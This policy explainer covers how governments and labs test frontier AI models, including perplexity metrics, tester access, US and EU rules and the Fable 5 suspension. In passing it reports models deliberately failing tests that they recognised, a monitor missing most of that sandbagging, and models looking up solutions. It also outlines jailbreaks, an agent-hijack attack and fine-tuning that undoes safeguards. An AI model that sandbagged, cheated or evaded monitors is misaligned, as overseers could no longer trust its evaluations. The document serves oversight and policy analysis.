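Labs can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models, looking for behaviour such as deception or willingness to help with misuse. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

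Refusals can complicate a comparison between models. On OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but gave more wrong answers. Which company's models did better depends on whether a wrong answer is considered worse than a refusal.

OpenAI said the companies weren't aiming for exact like-for-like comparisons, because each had different access to the other's models and knew its own models much better. The exercise also wasn't designed to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But a similar exchange of biology and cyber tests could show how much better each lab's model does on its own lab's tests. A government body could hold the results so neither lab would have to reveal them to a competitor.

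### Could perplexity be a common measure?

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare their models and help set shared safety standards. Measuring perplexity requires no exam questions or hacking tasks.

As a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to every possible next token. If the text has T tokens, and the model gave probability pₜ to the one that actually came at position t, its average loss is

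L = −(1/T) Σ ln pₜ

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports L, and lower is better.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that OpenAI associates with different scores. The perplexities in the table are based on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

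| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major new abilities in cyber and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 2.0 | New abilities that OpenAI can't yet name |

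Perplexity avoids many of the problems with other tests. Testers measure it on the base model, before the developer trains it to refuse requests, so there are no refusals to score. They don't need tools, a harness or a token budget. A lab can also measure it during training, months before anyone could run a full cyber test.

Labs can't directly compare their published loss figures, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of text. The first splits it into 250 tokens with an average loss of 1.0 per token, and the second into 320 tokens with an average loss of 0.8. The second has a lower average loss but a higher total loss, 256 compared with 250, because it made more predictions.

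To correct for this, testers can divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, a unit that doesn't depend on the model, and by ln 2 to convert the result to bits:

bits per byte = L × T / (number of bytes × ln 2)

The first model scores 0.361 bits per byte and the second 0.369, so the first predicts the text slightly better.

The same problem may affect OpenAI's own figures. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). The newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary and so tends to use fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Without a correction, the later models would look worse than they are.

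Bits per byte makes scores comparable only if every lab uses the same text. OpenAI measures its models on a private sample of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and it could hardly share that code with its rivals. CAISI or UK AISI could instead keep a set of unpublished texts and have each lab's base model tested on them under supervision. The set would also need to be large enough. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI admits its own sample is small.

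Even then, a low score on code would be weak evidence of how much a model could help someone make a weapon. *PALOMA* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures perplexity separately on different kinds of text because results on one kind may not predict results on another. If a lab removed virology papers from a model's training data, for example, the model might become much less useful to someone making a biological weapon while its score on code barely changed.

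Officials could add biology papers to the test set, but a model that predicts those papers well may still give bad advice. A model can also learn to predict a common mistake very well. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers have said a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy.

Perplexity also doesn't measure what developers add after the base model is finished. For example, training a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Pachocki acknowledged this limitation, along with three others that Mint's *Explained* lists: scores are hard to compare between labs, they don't correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach.

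OpenAI's models show how large this gap can be. Mowshowitz observes that the company's perplexity scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. In government tests during that period, its Cybench scores roughly doubled between o1-preview and GPT-5. The test conditions may have differed somewhat, but a limit based only on perplexity would probably have missed most of that increase.

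The best argument for the proposal is that new abilities have often surprised developers. Models that predict text better also tend to do better on benchmarks, so a sharp drop in perplexity is a reason to look for dangers that nobody has written a test for. But Pachocki himself said it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which scores. That makes it hard to justify any particular score as the point where a model becomes dangerous.

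OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and it suggests that the first shared limit should depend on whether developers can still monitor their models. PYMNTS reports that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. If labs agree on a limit, its most practical use for government testers may be to decide when a model needs further testing. A new base model that crossed the agreed score would go through a full set of biology, chemistry and cyber tests, and the results would determine what safeguards it needed.

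## What access do government testers get, and who sees their results?

Government testers can evaluate only the version of a model they can access, and only for as long as they have access. For an unreleased American model, both depend on the developer's consent. The developer and a small group of officials see the results, but the public has seen very few of them since June 2026.

### Six kinds of access

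Suppose officials give a new model 100 hacking tasks to find out whether it could help criminals break into a company's network. Through the public interface, the model completes 4 tasks, fails 6 and refuses 90. (These numbers are invented.) Officials now know roughly what a customer could get by asking, but not whether the model could do the 90 tasks it refused.

Suppose a model completes 4 tasks when officials test it with its safeguards on. The developer then gives them a version with reduced safeguards, which completes 45, so the safeguards had blocked the other 41. But a developer may remove only some safeguards, as happened in CAISI's July tests. If officials don't know which safeguards remain, they may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

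Reasoning traces, the text a model writes to itself before it answers, help explain the 55 failures. Testers might find that the model ran out of tokens in 20 tasks, misread the instructions in 5, and recognised the test and failed on purpose in 3. They could fix the first two problems and rerun those tasks. Deliberate failure is harder to catch than it used to be, since a monitor that read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning missed most of the cases where it failed on purpose.

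With fine-tuning access, testers can train the model further on examples of hacking. If it then completes 60 tasks, it had abilities that prompting didn't bring out. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and retrain, to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High capability in both areas.

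A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Without them, a tester has to look for jailbreaks by trying prompts and reading the replies. Having the weights lets a tester calculate which small changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely, and keep making those changes until the model produces that answer. An agency that holds the weights can also run the model on its own computers, so its secret questions never pass through the developer's servers.

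The developer's own test records show whether it reported its results fairly or left out some runs. Records of the training data could also show whether the model had been trained on the answers to a test.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors need a model's weights and documents about its training and internal tests, as well as black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and read outputs. A tester with only black-box access who finds a dangerous answer has found a real danger, but finding none proves much less, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. The weights make the search more efficient, and the documents show where to search.

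Black-box tests can understate the danger a closed model poses, even though its customers also have only black-box access. Testers have a few weeks, while thousands of customers can look for jailbreaks for as long as the model is on sale. Someone who stole the weights wouldn't need a jailbreak.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) added some evidence in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They found that attacks on a model's weights or internal activity gave a conservative estimate of how well new prompt attacks would work, and that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo a developer's attempt to remove dangerous knowledge. If this holds for frontier models, a short test with deep access could reveal weaknesses that customers would take much longer to find. However, the experiments used much smaller models. Casper also worked on both papers, so this isn't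 independent confirmation.

### What the May 2026 agreements provide

CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before and after release. According to NIST, developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they don't always. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. A weapons expert with a security clearance could therefore question an unreleased model about subjects that CAISI's unclassified tests have to avoid.

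NIST's announcement doesn't mention access to reasoning traces, fine-tuning, weights or the labs' test records. The labs may provide some of this access privately, but an outsider can't tell from the announcement whether CAISI can do more than send prompts to a model with reduced safeguards.

Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* pointed out that CAISI has no permanent legal standing, so a future administration could close it without asking Congress. White House officials told CAISI to take down the announcement of the arrangement while they finished the June executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal report that relied on unnamed sources.

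### What section 3(b) of the executive order adds

Section 3(b) of Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for AI developers. Under the framework, developers can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

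An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final order sets a maximum of 30 days, so a developer that planned to give its partners a model on 1 October could let officials in as early as 1 September or as late as 30 September and still comply.

Thirty days is enough for most automated tests, and would have been enough for the attack on a hardened browser that took Astra 41 hours in OpenAI's tests. It is far too short for a laboratory trial with volunteers. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get access, which is before the public does, so officials could keep testing until the public release if the developer agreed.

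Officials need to run a model on the classified benchmark before they can say whether the order covers it, but the order doesn't specify whether the time this takes counts towards the 30 days. It also doesn't specify what kind of "access" it means. On a literal reading, a developer could take part by offering only the customer version of its model, with every safeguard in place.

The unpublished framework may specify what access government testers get and who sees their results. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), citing three unnamed sources, reported that only the companies in the process would see the details.

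The order is more detailed about protecting the developers. It makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These requirements make it safer for a lab to hand over a model, but a nondisclosure rule could stop officials from publishing what they find.

Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release, so a lab can refuse to take part without breaking any rule. Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have imposed such requirements by order alone, because it would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

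Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that such a lab could still be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity help or being chosen as a trusted partner for early access to models. They also advised developers to consider security clearances for staff who would handle classified tests. Without cleared staff, a lab might not be able to discuss the reasons for its own result.

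### How long do testers really have?

Developers' public accounts rarely say how many days government testers had. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff tested Fable 5's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total" in the weeks before launch. A total of 4,000 hours, for example, would be about 25 people working full time for four weeks. But the figure combines all four groups, so it doesn't show how much of the testing CAISI did.

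At the end of June, Anthropic committed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. The company also promised technical staff to work beside the evaluators and computing power for government tests. These offers are useful, especially for an office as small as CAISI, but the commitment doesn't include a minimum number of days of early access or mention fine-tuning or weights.

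### How access differs by developer

The table shows what the US government can test without any new law.

| Developer | Access before release | Access after release | What testers lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | Yes, often with reduced safeguards | Yes, by agreement | Any right to insist |
| An American lab with no agreement | None, unless it volunteers | Public interface | A version without safeguards |
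| Developers of downloadable models, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai | None | Weights, fine-tuning and reasoning traces | The developer's test records |
| A foreign lab that keeps its weights private | None, unless it volunteers | Public interface, if it is available abroad | A version without safeguards |

The five labs in the first row don't include Meta, which also builds frontier models, although Tom's Hardware described the five in May as every major American frontier lab. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary system can have gaps if it leaves out a developer, or if officials define covered models too narrowly or have too little time to test them.

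The government can examine downloadable Chinese models more deeply than most American ones. CAISI needs no permission to retrain GLM-5.2 or study its weights, although its published reports on Chinese models relied mainly on prompts and tools. But CAISI can download these models only when everyone else can, and the developer can't recall the copies. CAISI can use its test results to warn network defenders about a danger, but they come too late to influence the release.

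It is also unclear whether the White House framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a question Conner raised. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to the American models that make up much of its work. Astra was released in September, a month after the White House finished the framework. UK AISI tested the model before its release, but may have received it before the framework was finished.

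### The European Union can demand access

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model whether or not its developer agrees. The office can do so if the documents it has already requested aren't enough to show whether the developer is following the law, or to investigate systemic risks, such as a danger to public safety across the Union. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation.

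The Commission can then request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights or fine-tuning, but "appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include them. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing, which matters because it has few testers of its own compared with the labs.

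Each request has to include the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the possible fine. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, and it doesn't seem to have announced any evaluation under Article 92 yet. A developer might challenge its first demand for deep access in court. The Act also doesn't require developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. CAISI and UK AISI have no legal power to demand access, but so far they have had much more experience with unreleased models.

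### Why the labs limit access

The labs' best reason for not giving testers a model's weights is the risk of theft. Someone who steals the weights can run the model for years without the developer's filters and can train away its refusals. Every extra computer that holds the weights gives thieves another target. The Congressional Research Service made a similar point about the executive order, warning that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

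Labs also want to protect trade secrets. A rival could use reasoning traces to train its own model, and internal test records may reveal how a lab trains its models. The Congressional Research Service noted that companies in the framework may face more probing questions about model design, training data and their own red-teaming results. Leaks become more likely as more agencies take part, and government testers sometimes go on to work for other labs.

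These are strong reasons to withhold weights but much weaker reasons to withhold other kinds of access. A lab can let officials use a reduced-safeguard model on its own servers, run fine-tuning jobs there for them, and show test records to a few of them at its offices. A lab that refuses all of this may be protecting its secrets, or it may want to avoid a finding that would delay a release.

Governments also have secrets to protect. In March 2026, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

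One technique for this kind of problem is the secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. A test could work like this:

1. The lab encrypts its model, and the agency encrypts its questions.
2. Both sides inspect the program that will run the test and agree on what it may output, such as a total score.
3. The chip produces a signed proof that the enclave is running that exact program.
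4. Each side checks the proof and sends its key to the enclave.
5. The enclave decrypts the model and the questions, runs the test and releases only the agreed output.

The enclave hides the weights from the agency and the questions from the lab, but a serious test of dangerous abilities needs more than a total score. CAISI found models looking up solutions only because it could search the records of what they had done. If the enclave released such records, the lab could work out many of the secret questions, but without them nobody could check how the model got its score. The two sides might let a program inside the enclave search for cheating, but they would then have to trust that program.

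### What developers fixed after government tests

Government tests have led to several fixes. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reported that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. CAISI's staff combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent. The attack, which worked about half the time, let them control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

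UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI had given AISI's testers versions of the models trained to help with any request, as well as the reasoning of its misuse monitors. Testers could use that reasoning to see why one prompt was flagged and change the next.

Anthropic's 2025 account of its work with the two institutes describes a similar arrangement. The company gave testers model versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected and let them see the scores its classifiers gave each attempt. One universal jailbreak, a method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, hid harmful conversations from the classifiers. Anthropic said it redesigned its safeguards in response rather than only blocking that method.

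CAISI can therefore find serious flaws, even though OpenAI and Anthropic credited it with none in their reports on GPT-5.6 and on Mythos and Fable. All these examples concern safeguards or ordinary software security, which a developer can repair quickly. A finding that a model is too capable would be harder to act on, because the developer would have to restrict or delay the model. The companies also chose which examples to describe, so outsiders can't tell how many findings they left unfixed.

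### Who suspended Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Any foreign user would need an export licence, even inside the United States, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

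The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

The evidence behind the order seems to have come from a private company, Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government's letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

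Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and found that less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. If that's right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic had a lot to gain from this conclusion, and neither the government nor CAISI has published its own analysis.

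CAISI's role before the order was small. According to Transformer, officials reportedly briefed CAISI's head, Chris Fall, on the model's capabilities, and Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials the following Monday. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring the models.

CAISI was more involved in the repair. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also stops more harmless coding requests. CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". The government allowed Mythos 5 back for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost three weeks.

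The order restricted who could use the models, but the remedy, a new classifier, changed what Fable 5 would answer. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals. This mismatch suggests that officials were worried mainly about the jailbreak and used export controls because they were the quickest power available.

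The episode also showed that there was no agreed rule for judging how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, then began to draft one. They proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the other two, since it was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The June proposal had no formula for combining the four scores, so officials could have used it and still disagreed about whether to suspend the model.

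OpenAI faced a milder version of the same pressure. In late June, at the government's request, it at first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

These cases make it harder to call the American system voluntary. The title of the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) goes further, but it seems too strong for the order itself, since a lab can still legally release a model without showing it to anyone. The Commerce Department could restrict that model days later, however, so early testing may look safer to the lab. Fable 5 shows that such testing offers limited protection, because the US government had helped test its safeguards before launch.

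Anthropic said it supported letting the government block unsafe releases, as long as it did so through a transparent process set out in law. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also called for legislation, arguing that a later president could easily undo executive measures. The argument against legislation is that Congress may take years to agree on a process, while models improve in months. A fixed process could also have been too slow if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared.

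### Who sees the results?

Before June 2026, CAISI could share its findings with the public and other researchers. Officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, then told it to stop, according to Hindustan Times. Some in the administration saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power.

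CAISI still published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 after the instruction, perhaps because the AI Action Plan requires it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. It had never published many detailed results for American models, so the public lost less information about them than one might assume from the word "halt".

Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 8 November. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

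According to the same account, people disagreed about the reported request that the centre's officials report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that political staff could alter or play down findings to suit the industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

An office that the president's staff listen to might have more influence than CAISI had over Fable 5, when officials seem to have largely ignored CAISI's tests. But if the results stay secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had followed the testers' advice or changed it. Publishing even a short summary without the dangerous details would make interference easier to spot.

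Much of what the public currently learns about American government tests comes from the companies, which have little reason to publicise a test that went badly. For example, Anthropic said in its announcement that CAISI found Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong, but readers can't check this against a report from CAISI. UK AISI still publishes some of its results, so British testers are now one of the main public sources on American models.

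NIST still issues guidance, such as October's advice on containing AI agents and November's draft guide to uplift trials, but these documents contain no findings about any lab's model.
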